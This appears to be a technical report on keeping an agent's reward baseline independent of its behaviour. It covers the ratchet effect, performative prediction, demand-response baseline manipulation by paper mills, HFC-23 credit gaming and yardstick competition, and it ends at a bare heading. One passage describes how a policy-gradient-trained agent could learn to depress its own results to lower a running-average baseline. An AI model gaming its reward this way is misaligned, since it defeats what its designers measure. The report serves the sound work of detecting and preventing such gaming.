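# Keeping an agent's baseline independent of its behaviour: peer yardsticks, frozen references and held-out comparison groups

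## Why the baseline in a reward must not depend on the agent

Many schemes reward an agent, which may be a worker, a firm or a computer program, for doing better than expected. The expected result is the baseline, and the reward is the actual result minus the baseline. For example, a company may pay commission on sales relative to a monthly goal. Soviet planners judged factory managers against a plan target. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, compares some groups of doctors and hospitals with a spending benchmark based partly on their own past spending.

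Designers subtract a baseline because a raw result reflects both the agent's contribution and circumstances outside its control. A salesperson in a rich district sells more than an equally good one in a poor district, and beer sales rise in a hot summer however well anyone sells. A good baseline removes differences in difficulty and the luck shared by everyone in the same position, but it cannot remove luck that affects only one agent in one round.

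A help-desk agent might handle 100 customer cases a round and, with ordinary effort, normally solve 60 of them. If each case independently has a 60 per cent chance of success, the number solved has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9, so solving 55 or 65 in a round is unremarkable. If new products and customers also move the normal rate by 2 percentage points a round, a fixed baseline of 60 soon becomes inaccurate. Updating the baseline from the agent's recent results could track these changes, but it would also make the baseline depend on the agent's behaviour.

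### The ratchet effect

Suppose that after each round the designer moves the baseline a fraction λ of the way to the latest result:

next baseline = (1 − λ) × old baseline + λ × latest result

Now let the agent work harder for a single round and solve one extra case. It earns one point at once. The next baseline is higher by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), the one after that by λ(1 − λ)², and each of these increases is a deduction from a later reward. Added up, the deductions come to exactly one point. The rule takes back the whole gain, only later, and the agent comes out ahead only because it cares less about later rounds. If it values a point next round at δ of a point now, the deductions cost it λδ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)) in today's terms. Subtracting that from one leaves

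share kept = (1 − δ) / (1 − δ(1 − λ))

With δ = 0.95 and λ = 0.2, the share is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21 per cent. With λ = 0, the agent keeps everything. The share is the same for lasting and brief improvements. A permanent extra case per round has a present value of 20 points under a fixed baseline and about 4.2 under the moving one. As δ approaches 1, the share goes to zero, so the agents that plan furthest ahead have the least reason to improve.

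Economists call it the ratchet effect when an agent holds back effort because good results now would raise its target later. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) wrote that economic planners almost universally use current performance to set future targets, and he modelled an enterprise that weighs its current reward against the more ambitious target that would follow. Bhaskar (2014) recounts that the problem was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning in the 1950s. It also arises in capitalist firms, for instance when a firm installs new equipment and nobody yet knows what to expect from it.

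Weitzman took the rule for revising targets as given. The review *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole later derived the ratchet without assuming such a rule, as an equilibrium that arises when the planner cannot commit in advance. This version is more worrying for a designer, because announcing λ = 0 achieves little if the agent expects the designer to reconsider next year after seeing the results.

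Under the rule above, an agent that drops a case loses one point now and regains about 0.79 later, so failing on purpose is a net loss. The agent gains by saving effort, and it stops trying once the effort for an extra case exceeds 21 per cent of what the case is worth to the designer (if a point of reward equals a point of value). Deliberate failure can become profitable when later points count for more than present ones. If the designer announced that each point would count double from the next round on, every dropped case would bring back about 1.58 points for the one lost.

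*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) studies this effect in the sales force of CCU, the largest drinks producer in Chile. About 65 per cent of a salesperson's pay depended on performance, most of it on the ratio of sales to a monthly goal. Before August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set the goals at their discretion, and some raised them steeply after a good month while others hardly changed them. The company then set everyone's goals by one public formula: 25 per cent of last month's sales, 15 per cent of the month before, 10 per cent of the month before that, and 50 per cent of the same month a year earlier. The change reduced ratcheting for salespeople with harsh supervisors and increased it for those with lenient ones.

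Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19 per cent on average. They estimate that removing supervisors' ratcheting altogether would have raised sales by 34 to 39 per cent, but treat this as an upper bound because no firm can credibly promise never to look at past sales. Even a little ratcheting is a poor compromise, because the first increase does the most damage. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced output by twice as much as going from average to high. The formula for the share kept shows the same pattern: raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the agent's share by 79 percentage points, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers it by only about 9 more.

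The size of the loss also depends on how long past sales affect the target. In the model that Bojilov and colleagues use, the goal responds only to the previous period's sales, so an extra sale raises only the next goal. The salesperson then keeps 1 − δλ of the sale's value, or 81 per cent with the δ and λ that gave 21 per cent above. CCU's actual formula uses sales from more past periods, and its weights add up to one, so an extra sale eventually raises later goals by one sale in total, as in the 21 per cent case. If commission were linear, a salesperson with a monthly δ of 0.95 would keep about 27 per cent of the value of an extra sale, and one with a δ of 0.99 less than 7 per cent.

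The 19 per cent figure deserves some caution. The restructuring changed other things at the same time, although the paper controls for these in several ways, and a separate comparison using salespeople who had changed supervisor before August 2016 found no statistically significant effect. Daily sales at CCU also fell as people passed their monthly goal, by 27 per cent once they were more than 20 per cent above it. This looks like ratcheting, which is how the paper interprets it, but salespeople also had another reason to slow down, because commission stopped rising at 125 per cent of the goal.

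However, *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of high-level managers based on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results but still rejected the ratchet effect. It tested whether good results made later targets feel harder to reach. A target may rise because the job has become easier, in which case the manager loses nothing by having done well. A rising target therefore does not by itself prove that anyone is holding back. To find out, a designer would need to compare the target with what ordinary effort would now achieve.

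### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If a baseline has fallen along with the agent's effort, retraining it on fresh data until its forecasts are accurate won't fix the problem. Research on performative prediction explains why.

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the thing it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it judges them risky, which makes default more likely. The paper analyses the usual response to such shifts, which is to repeatedly retrain the model on data that its deployment has influenced. If the model's effect on the data is small enough and the loss function is well behaved, this process converges to a performatively stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces and retraining no longer changes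 it.

Their biased-coin example shows that a stable forecast can still influence the outcome it predicts. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance when the published forecast is 50 per cent, and each point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecaster who retrains on the data will next publish 60, which raises the frequency to 62. Publishing 62 raises it to 62.4, and the forecasts converge on 62.5. Forecast and frequency then agree exactly, but the frequency is still 2.5 points higher than it would be under a forecast of 50. The forecast with the smallest average squared error, counting its own influence, is about 66.7.

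The problem is worse at the help desk. Suppose the agent has eased off and now solves 50 cases a round. The retrained baseline settles at 50, so its average error is zero, and so is the agent's average reward. If the agent had settled at 40 or 70, the baseline would have settled there too, with the same perfect fit. Every level of effort is a stable point, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent is trying. Retraining harder makes the problem worse, because a baseline re-estimated entirely from the last round has λ = 1, and the agent keeps only 1 − δ, or 5 per cent, of an improvement. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a gentler variant that adds a regularisation term to slow the retraining and prevent large jumps. At the help desk this amounts to a smaller λ, which reduces the agent's influence on the baseline but does not remove it.

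Later work strengthens the case against relying on stability. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, call repeated retraining "an inadequate method" of dealing with such shifts and construct a problem in which it converges to the worst available model. In their example, each round of retraining multiplies the model's parameter by a constant that depends on how strongly the data respond. If that constant is below 1, the parameter shrinks to zero, and a designer watching the retraining would see smooth convergence. But if the constant is also above one half, zero is the point at which the true loss, measured on the data that each model would itself produce, is highest.

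*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still match them on average, even within each subgroup from a list fixed beforehand. But the paper also constructs a case in which such predictions pass every test of this kind and explain none of the variation in outcomes. Someone who saw only the data could easily conclude that the forecast had no influence. An audit that compares past baselines with past results therefore cannot show that a baseline is independent of the agent. To show that, the auditor has to look at where the baseline gets its data.

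Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data, which limits how much of this literature carries over. A help-desk agent that thinks ahead violates this assumption, because its effort depends on how the baseline will move as well as on where it is today. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) does model people who respond strategically to a rule that changes every round, such as college applicants who raise their test scores, but new agents arrive each round. An applicant responds to the current rule and never meets the next one. This is the case δ = 0, and the ratchet disappears because it requires an agent that is still there, and still cares, after the update.

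### Two things called a baseline

In machine learning, "baseline" usually has a different meaning, a value used to reduce noise in policy-gradient training. That kind of baseline is harmless even when it comes from the agent's own results.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do; for a language model it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Policy-gradient training samples answers, scores them, and shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it, the update is the average of

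(R(s, a) − b(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward for answer a to prompt s, π is the policy, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and b(s) is the baseline. As long as b does not depend on which answer came up, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. The proof takes one line. The baseline's contribution is b(s) times the sum over all answers of π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s), which equals b(s) times the gradient of the summed probabilities. Probabilities always sum to 1, so that gradient is zero. What b does change is the scatter of the update around its mean, and a well-chosen b makes training much steadier.

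Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline for each. In its original form, GRPO also penalizes the model for departing from its starting point, through a term called the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant, Dr. GRPO, whose baseline is the plain average. Because this average includes the answer being scored, the baseline is not quite independent of that answer. For a group of N answers, the overlap multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N but doesn't change its direction.

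A model does not gain by spoiling one answer to lower the average that its other answers are compared with. Suppose it gives eight answers to one help-desk case, and five solve it. With a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, the baseline is the average reward, 0.625, so each success scores +0.375 and each failure −0.625. If one of the five had failed instead, the baseline would drop to 0.5 and the four remaining successes would each score +0.5. The spoiled answer would score −0.5 and get no credit for raising the other scores, so training would make it less likely.

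A payoff baseline works differently because it is part of the agent's reward, and the agent's objective is the sum of results minus baselines over many rounds. A lower result today lowers later baselines, and those lower baselines add to the sum. A noise-reducing baseline becomes a payoff baseline when the agent's objective spans several updates of the baseline. An engineer can cause this without noticing. Suppose she trains the help-desk agent on episodes of fifty rounds, defines each round's reward as the result minus a running average of the agent's earlier results, and credits every action with all the reward that follows it. The running average is then part of the environment, and policy-gradient training will learn to exploit the ratchet as readily as any other way of raising the total. She can avoid the problem by keeping the raw result as the reward and, only when computing the update,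 subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the current action.

### Accuracy and adaptivity

A baseline is independent if no action or report of the rewarded agent can change it. In the simple rule above, this holds only when λ = 0. Independence restores the agent's full incentive, but it has two possible drawbacks. These are the criteria for judging every remedy in the rest of this report.

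Accuracy is how close the baseline comes to what would have happened with ordinary effort. This differs from accuracy in the forecaster's sense: a baseline of 50 for an agent that has slackened to 50 fits the data perfectly and is 10 points off. Adaptivity is how fast the baseline follows real changes in conditions. For the help desk the trade-off looks like this, with δ = 0.95, a baseline that starts out correct, an agent that in fact makes an ordinary effort throughout, and a drift of 2 points a round that keeps to one direction:

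| λ | Share of an improvement that the agent keeps | Distance behind the normal rate after ten rounds | Long-run random error in the baseline (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 points | none |
| 0.1 | 34% | 13 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.2 | 21% | 9 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4 points | 2.8 points |
| 1 | 5% | 2 points | 4.9 points |

The middle rows are unattractive. At λ = 0.2, the designer loses four fifths of the incentive and the baseline still trails by 9 points.

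The frozen baseline in the top row has its own drawback. After ten rounds, it is 20 points away from the result of ordinary effort, about four times the standard deviation due to chance. If pay rises linearly with cases solved, this error does not change what the agent gains from solving one more case, but the designer pays too much or too little and cannot tell whether a result reflects the agent's effort or drift in the normal rate. Few real schemes are linear, however. Commission at CCU began at roughly 75 per cent of the goal and stopped rising at 125 per cent. With a baseline of 60, those limits are 45 and 75 cases. Once the normal rate has drifted up to 80 or down to 40, an agent working at the ordinary level is outside them, and solving one case more or less does not change its pay.

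The table covers only baselines that track changing conditions through the agent's own results. A designer can also track them through results the agent does not produce, such as those of other agents or of cases somebody else handles. The baseline can then change every round without the agent's improvements reducing its later rewards. The baseline's accuracy depends on how closely those agents and cases resemble the agent and its own cases, and its independence depends on whether the agent can affect their results.

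## Finding the ways an agent can move its own baseline

Before the scheme starts, a designer can check whether its baseline is independent. The designer first lists everything that goes into the baseline: past results, forecasts, labels, the cases chosen for comparison, and the start and end dates of data collection. For each item, the designer then asks whether anything the agent does or reports could change it. The agent can influence these items in five ways, shown here for the help desk.

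| Route | How the help-desk agent could use it |
|---|---|
| Past results | It eases off this month, and next month's baseline is an average that includes this month. |
| Its own reports | It records how hard each case is, and the baseline is lower for hard cases. |
| Choice of comparison cases | It can mark a round as exceptional, which drops that round from the average. |
| Effects on other agents | Its colleagues' results set the baseline, and it passes them its worst cases. |
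| Effects on the environment | The baseline falls when the queue is long, and it lets the queue grow. |

The auditor can test for the first three routes by changing one thing the agent could have done differently in a past round, then recalculating the baseline for every later round. If any of those baselines changes, the baseline isn't independent. The recalculation doesn't show effects on colleagues or the environment, because they depend on how other people respond. To find them, the auditor has to talk to someone who knows how the work is done.

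The next step is to compare what the agent gives up by making the move with what it gains in later rewards. An agent usually gives up little by making a false report, but it may have to give up much more if it has to change its behaviour. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that tailors its subsidies to each person, for example to get travellers out of their cars. In earlier models, the agent could report a false profile. Here the regulator infers the profile from past choices, so a traveller who wants a larger subsidy has to keep choosing like someone who dislikes the bus, and gives up trips they would have preferred. The paper proves an upper limit on what such a traveller can gain, and the limit gets tighter as the profiles become harder to tell apart.

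This is reassuring only if the same choices both inform the regulator and earn the subsidy, as they do in that model. If the agent knows which periods set the baseline and which earn the reward, it can change its behaviour in the first to move the baseline, then behave normally in the second.

### A frozen model can still have live inputs

Freezing a forecasting model keeps its weights fixed, but its forecasts also depend on its inputs, which the agent may control.

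Suppose the help desk trains a model on last year's data, freezes it, and uses it to set the baseline:

baseline = 12 + 0.8 × average number of cases solved in the last ten rounds

An agent that normally solves 60 cases gets an accurate baseline of 12 + 48 = 60. If it solves one extra case today, the ten-round average rises by 0.1 and each of the next ten baselines rises by 0.08. The agent gains one point now but loses 0.8 points over those ten rounds. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, the later losses are worth about 0.61 points today, so the agent keeps 39 per cent of the improvement and the ratchet returns even though no weight has changed.

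The agent's recent results are the obvious input to look for, but a frozen model might also use the difficulty labels that the agent assigns or the length of its queue. An auditor therefore has to trace each live input to its source, not just confirm that the model file is the same as last year.

### A worked case: paying customers to use less electricity

In electricity demand response, for example, the grid operator declares an event when the grid is under strain and pays customers for using less than they otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what they would have used, so the operator estimates it from each customer's own consumption on recent days without an event. The reward is this baseline minus actual use, so the customer gains by raising the baseline.

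The baseline formulas are public and fixed. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists those of three US grid operators. For a weekday event, California's operator averages the last ten ordinary days, New York's averages the highest five of the last ten, and PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic region, averages the highest four of the last five.

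All three leave event days out of the average, so a customer who makes a real saving on an event day doesn't lower its next baseline. But the customer then also knows which days set the baseline and which days pay.

A customer whose baseline is its average use over the last ten ordinary days can raise that baseline by wasting electricity. Suppose it pays $0.20 for a kilowatt-hour (kWh) and receives $3 for each kWh it uses below the baseline during an event. Ellman and Xiao (2021) use these prices in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules* to model a voluntary programme run by Consolidated Edison, the utility serving New York City. If the customer wastes 1 kWh during the relevant hours on each of the ten days before an event, the extra electricity costs $2. The baseline rises by 1 kWh, and the customer receives $3 more on the day of the event without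 saving anything extra. If a second event follows the next day, the customer receives another $3, because the first event day did not enter the average.

The customer usually doesn't know when the next event will come. Ellman and Xiao show that for a plain average and a linear payment, the expected gain from using one more kWh on an ordinary day is

gain = M × r / N

where r is the payment per kWh, N is the number of days averaged, and M is the expected number of future events whose baseline will include that day. Here r/N is $0.30, so wasting electricity at $0.20 per kWh pays off once M exceeds two thirds.

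The programme expects about three events in a season of 150 days, so the chance p of an event on each day is 2 per cent. An ordinary day stays in the average until N more ordinary days have passed, and an average of p/(1 − p) event days occur for each of those. Away from the end of the season, M is therefore N × p/(1 − p), and the gain is r × p/(1 − p), or about 6 cents. Wasting electricity would lose money at that rate. But a customer with a battery can charge it during the relevant hours and use the energy later, which costs only about 2 cents per kWh in losses, so inflating the baseline is profitable for that customer all season. If a heatwave makes an event likely on each of the next two days, M rises to about 1 or more, and turning on appliances becomes profitable too.

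The answer does not depend on N, because a longer averaging period makes each day count for less but also for longer, and the two effects cancel. Averaging over twenty days instead of ten will therefore not reduce gaming, at least when events are equally likely every day. In Wang and Tang's simulations, when the baseline averaged all the days in the window, manipulation hardly changed as the window grew from three days to seven.

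For many customers, 20 cents is also an overestimate of the cost, because extra electricity usually has some use. A customer who cools a building until one more kWh is worth exactly its price loses almost nothing by cooling it slightly more.

#### What the models predict

Wang and Tang treat the customer's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone making a sequence of choices under uncertainty. Each day the customer knows its recent consumption, whether today is an event day and how much it values electricity today, then chooses how much to use. They prove that the best plan is to use no less than normal on ordinary days and no more than normal on event days. The customer cuts its use during an event only if its baseline is above a threshold, since otherwise the payment is too small to make up for using less.

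Wang and Tang took one apartment's electricity consumption from 2015, added random noise to create more data, and simulated 93-day seasons with events on roughly 30 per cent of days. Manipulation increased with the payment. It almost vanished when the payment was half the retail price of electricity and the baseline averaged all seven days in the window. Averaging only the few highest days increased it. The results assume a perfectly calculating customer and rely on data from a single home, so they are weak evidence of how many real customers would manipulate their baselines.

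Ellman and Xiao's simulations separate true savings from apparent ones. An earlier conference paper by Ellman and Xiao, *Customer Incentives for Gaming Demand Response Baselines*, gives these results for a customer who can shift 1 kWh with a battery and another by changing its use of appliances:

| Customer | True saving over the season | Saving the utility pays for | Cost to the utility per kWh truly saved |
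|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot raise its use on ordinary days | 6.0 kWh | 6.0 kWh | $3.00 |
| Can raise it, but has no idea when events will come | 6.0 kWh | 9.0 kWh | $4.50 |
| Can raise it, and knows two days when events are likely | 6.0 kWh | 10.1 kWh | $5.10 |

The true saving is the same in every row. A utility that looked only at whether customers cut their use during events would miss that it was paying up to 70 per cent too much. Customers don't need good forecasts for this. In the later paper, a customer whose temperature forecasts were off by 5 degrees still got 90 per cent of the best possible benefit.

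Small rule changes can have effects that are hard to guess from reading the rules, so a designer should simulate an agent that tries to exploit them. For customers whose normal use varied a lot from day to day, Ellman and Xiao compared a rule that never pays less than zero with one that charges customers who exceed their baseline. With an efficient battery, adding the charge reduced the utility's cost per kWh truly saved from $5.20 to $4.40. With a less efficient battery, it raised the cost from $3.00 to $4.40. Without the charge, the customer with the less efficient battery didn't inflate its baseline at all, but it saved only 2.9 kWh instead of 6.0.

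### What real participants did

*Money for Nothing?* (Chen and Kleit, 2016) studied 71 participants in PJM's programme around Philadelphia, including colleges, hospitals and businesses, between January 2010 and August 2011. Participants offered reductions at a price, and a day became an event day when the operator accepted their offer. They could therefore influence which days went into their own baseline.

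Chen and Kleit illustrate this with a factory that makes steel on Mondays and Tuesdays, using 100 MW, and assembles ships for the rest of the week, using 60 MW. If the factory offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes from the steel days. The operator then pays it for a 40 MW reduction even though it has followed its usual schedule. This kind of gaming costs even less than inflating consumption, because the factory doesn't waste any electricity.

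The average baseline rose by 15 per cent over the period, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1 to 2 per cent. Part of the rise may have come from many small participants leaving during the first winter, which raises the average. But in a regression that compares each participant with itself, baselines also rose with experience, by about 0.9 MW for every 1,000 hours of past events, against an average of 11.8 MW. If the regression doesn't compare each participant with itself, the estimate is ten times larger, presumably because big users take part more often.

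Chen and Kleit also looked at days that were cooler than those in the participant's baseline. On such days the baseline is too high, but electricity prices are usually low, so someone offering genuine reductions has little reason to take part. Inexperienced participants made fewer offers on those days, while experienced ones were more willing to make them. Chen and Kleit put the turning point at around 500 hours of events, or about 40 event days, but this estimate comes from only one of their models. The coefficients of two others imply 12 to 14 hours. The direction is the same in all three, but the 500-hour figure is unreliable.

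The study's main weakness is that its data cover only event hours, so Chen and Kleit had to infer that participants raised their consumption on ordinary days. Experienced participants may also have become better at making genuine reductions, which would explain why they offered them more often but not why their baselines rose.

Enforcement documents fill some of this gap, because investigators could look inside the plants. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) pursued two paper mills in Maine that had joined a New England programme in July 2007. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) explains that the operator set a new participant's baseline from its first five business days, then updated it daily, skipping any day on which it had accepted an offer from the participant. A participant whose offers succeeded every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

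One of the mills, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, normally drew about 16 MW from the grid and generated the rest of its electricity itself. On each of the five days that counted towards its baseline, it turned down a generator shortly before 7 in the morning, drew about 19 MW until 6 in the evening, and then went back to 16. This cost about $10,000. Lincoln then offered reductions at the lowest permitted price almost every working day until February 2008, while running the mill as usual. The payments came to $5,015 for the first day and $445,901 in total, of which Lincoln kept 85 per cent. FERC found that Lincoln had manipulated the market and imposed a $5 million penalty. The case ended in a settlement, which FERC approved in 2016.

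The other mill, Rumford Paper, did the same on a larger scale. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford cut its generation by 30 to 40 MW during the five days and expected to spend $120,000 on replacement electricity, which it hoped to earn back within a week. The programme paid out $3.3 million over about six months. Rumford admitted that it had never reduced its consumption because of an accepted offer, but neither admitted nor denied fraud. The plan came from an energy consultant who received a share of the revenue, so a participant doesn't need hundreds of hours of experience if it can hire someone who already knows the method.

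These mills changed the results that set their baseline, submitted offers that misrepresented what they intended to do, and used those offers to keep later days out of the average. The near-frozen baseline did not protect the operator from any of this, because the mills had moved it before it froze. The same problem returns whenever a designer re-estimates a frozen baseline.

### Changing the activity that counts

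An agent can also raise its baseline by creating more of whatever the scheme pays it to remove, without manipulating the formula or the comparison days. The best-known example is HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn tradable carbon credits by destroying this gas. The baseline was the amount they would have released without the scheme, which depended on how much they generated. Destroying the gas cost little compared with the value of the credits, so a factory could profit by generating more of it.

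*Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that some factories in developing countries had generated less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that all these Russian projects increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels once more gas earned them more credits. A meter on the destruction unit would still have been accurate, because the factories did destroy the gas. Similarly, a help-desk agent could split one customer's problem into three cases and solve all three.

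### Signs that an agent has moved its baseline

If a scheme is already running, the data may show that the agent has found one of these routes. The easiest sign to look for is unusual behaviour only during measured periods. Lincoln's use of grid electricity jumped just before the programme's hours began and fell back when they ended, although the mill's own demand was much the same day and night. To rule out innocent causes such as shift patterns, the auditor should look at the same hours before the agent joined. This check won't catch an agent that inflates its results evenly at all times.

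A baseline that rises as the agent gains experience is also suspicious, particularly if conditions outside the scheme have hardly changed. If the scheme rewards high results, a falling baseline is suspicious instead. The auditor should follow the same agents over time, so that departures and new arrivals don't distort the average, and compare their baselines with something the agents cannot influence, such as demand in the whole area, which Chen and Kleit used.

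The best evidence that an agent has moved its baseline is a gap between the baseline and a randomised comparison. Ellman and Xiao cite an experiment by Wolak (2006) in Anaheim, California, in which randomly selected households could earn rebates for using less than a reference level on critical days. These households used about 12 per cent less in peak hours on those days than the control group. But they received rebates for reductions almost seven times as large as the comparison with the control group implied.

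Some of such a gap may come from the formula rather than from manipulation. A formula that picks out a customer's highest days will overstate normal use even if nobody games it. The auditor can separate the two causes by applying the same formula to the control group, whose members have no reason to inflate their baselines. For example, if the paid group has an average baseline of 12 kWh and uses 9 kWh during an event, it is paid for saving 3 kWh. If the control group uses 10 kWh, the true saving is only 1 kWh, which leaves a gap of 2 kWh. If the formula gives the control group a baseline of 10.5 kWh, then 0.5 kWh of the gap is the formula's own error, and the other 1.5 kWh comes from customers who moved their baseline.

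## Building a baseline from the results of peers

A yardstick sets the baseline from the results of comparable agents, excluding the one being rewarded. At the help desk, the designer could average the number of cases that ten other agents solved this round and reward the eleventh for the difference between its own count and that average. Solving an extra case then earns the agent one point now and does not reduce its later rewards, because its own results never enter its baseline. The designer can also recompute the baseline from scratch every round. If the designer did that with the agent's own results, the agent would keep only 5 per cent of the gain from an improvement.

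### Shleifer's mechanism

Economists worked out the theory of peer baselines for regulated monopolies. If a regulator sets a company's price to cover whatever the company spends, the company has little reason to spend less. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies instead.

Suppose several identical firms each serve their own area. A firm can lower its unit cost to c by first spending R(c) on better methods, and each further reduction costs more than the last. Customers buy q(p) units at price p. The regulator sees each firm's actual unit cost and spending, but it doesn't know the function R, so it can't work out how low c ought to be.

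Lowering c by a small amount saves that amount on each of the q units sold. The firm should keep going until the next reduction costs as much as it saves, which happens where

−R′(c) = q(p)

R′, the slope of R, is negative because a lower unit cost requires more spending, so −R′(c) is the extra spending per unit of further cost reduction. Efficiency also requires the price to equal the unit cost, so that customers buy exactly the units that are worth more to them than they cost to produce.

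The regulator can achieve both without knowing R:

1. It records every firm's unit cost and spending on cost reduction.
2. It sets firm i's price p equal to the average unit cost of the other firms.
3. It pays firm i a transfer T equal to the other firms' average spending on cost reduction.
4. It lets firm i keep any profit and bear any loss.

Firm i's profit is then

(p − c) × q(p) + T − R(c)

p and T come from the other firms, so firm i controls only c. It gains q(p) on its sales and spends −R′(c) per unit of cost reduction. Its profit is highest where these are equal, which is the efficient condition −R′(c) = q(p).

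Each firm's price also ends up equal to its own unit cost, because all firms choose the same cost. Suppose instead that firm A had a lower cost than firm B. A's price would reflect B's high cost and B's price would reflect A's low cost, so A would have the higher price and sell less. A would then have less reason than B to cut its costs, yet it would have cut them further, which is a contradiction. Since costs are equal, each firm's transfer also equals its own spending, and its profit is zero.

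For example, let the unit cost start at 10, let R(c) = 10 × (10 − c)², and let customers buy 120 − 10p units. Each firm cuts its cost to 8, where −R′(8) = 20 × 2 = 40 and q(8) = 120 − 80 = 40. It spends R(8) = 10 × 2² = 40 on the reduction, and the transfer repays it.

This works because each firm is left out of its own average. If the regulator instead paid each firm its own cost and its own spending, profit would be zero at every cost level and the firm would have no reason to lower its cost. Including the firm's cost as one of several weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose there are two firms and the price is the average of their costs, while the transfer is still based on the other firm's spending. A firm that lowers its cost by 1 then lowers its own price by 0.5 and keeps only half the saving. The condition becomes −R′(c) = q(p)/2, and the unit cost falls to only 9.33.

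If a regulator includes a firm's own costs in an average of N equally weighted firms, the firm keeps only 1 − 1/N of any saving it makes. The loss is very small among thousands of firms, but it can be large when the regulator weights the average by size and one firm is much larger than the rest. A firm with 40 per cent of the weight loses 40 per cent of its saving.

The result depends on the firms choosing their costs independently, since they would all gain by agreeing to keep costs high. The regulator must also be willing to let a high-cost firm lose money, because firms that expect a rescue expect the regulator to pay their own costs.

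### Removing shocks that everyone shares

A designer can also use peers' results to detect conditions that nobody could have forecast. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that comparing agents is useful only to the extent that they face the same uncertain conditions. If each agent's luck is independent of the others', the designer can't use peers' results to judge how hard an agent's job was, and subtracting those results makes the agent's reward depend on its peers' luck as well as its own.

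At the help desk, the number of cases one agent solves has a standard deviation of 4.9 and so a variance of 24. The average of ten peers has a variance of 24/10 = 2.4, so as a yardstick for the normal rate it is typically off by about 1.5 cases. The peers face the same new products and customers as the agent, so their average moves with the normal rate. Suppose a frozen baseline starts out exactly right, but the normal rate moves up or down by 2 cases at random each round. The frozen baseline's error variance is 4 after one round, 8 after two and 40 after ten, so the peer yardstick is already more accurate after one round.

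With fewer peers, the peer baseline takes longer to become more accurate than the frozen one. With three peers, its error variance is 8, and the frozen baseline's error variance exceeds that only from the third round. With a single peer, the variance is 24, and the frozen baseline is more accurate for the first five rounds.

So far we have assumed that the agent would do exactly as well as its peers if everyone made an ordinary effort. Now suppose that its cases are permanently harder or easier than its peers' cases, so that its normal rate differs from theirs by d. The peer yardstick's mean squared error is then 2.4 + d², compared with 4t for the frozen baseline after t rounds.

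| Permanent difference from ten peers | Yardstick's mean squared error | Rounds until the yardstick is more accurate than the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cases | 2.4 | 1 |
| 2 cases | 6.4 | 2 |
| 5 cases | 27.4 | 7 |
| 10 cases | 102.4 | 26 |

After one round, a difference of just 1.3 cases is enough to make the frozen baseline better. Adding peers won't help much, because it averages out luck but doesn't reduce the difference. With a thousand peers, a difference of 5 cases still gives an error of about 25.

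The designer could measure the difference between the agent and its ten peers before the scheme starts and add it to the yardstick. With ten rounds of data, the estimate has a variance of (24 + 2.4)/10, or 2.64, and the corrected yardstick has an error of about 5 whatever the true difference is. The correction is worth making if the difference exceeds about 1.6 cases. But an agent that knows about the measurement can gain a permanent advantage by doing badly for those ten rounds, much as the paper mills in Maine did over five days. The designer should therefore use rounds from before anyone knew about the scheme.

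A shock can also affect the agent and its peers to different degrees. If a faulty product lowers the peers' normal rate by 4 cases a round but the agent's by only 1, the yardstick drops by 4 and is off by 3, while the frozen baseline is off by 1. In general, the yardstick is less accurate than the frozen baseline when the agent's normal rate moves less than half as much as its peers'.

### Setting up a yardstick

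#### Choosing the peers

Good peers face the same changes in conditions as the agent, but the agent cannot affect their results. At the help desk, the person at the next desk faces the same changes but is a poor peer if the agent can pass its worst cases to them. Agents in another office who serve the same customers from a separate queue are a better choice. The designer should settle the list of peers before seeing any results and give the agent no say in it.

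The designer also has to choose which statistic of the peers' results to use. Some regulators use the upper quartile instead of the average to make the target more demanding. With few peers and one round of data, the upper quartile partly reflects luck. If ten equally good help-desk agents each normally solve 60 cases, the third-highest result will be about 63 by chance, so everyone's baseline will be about 3 cases too high.

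#### Adjusting for differences

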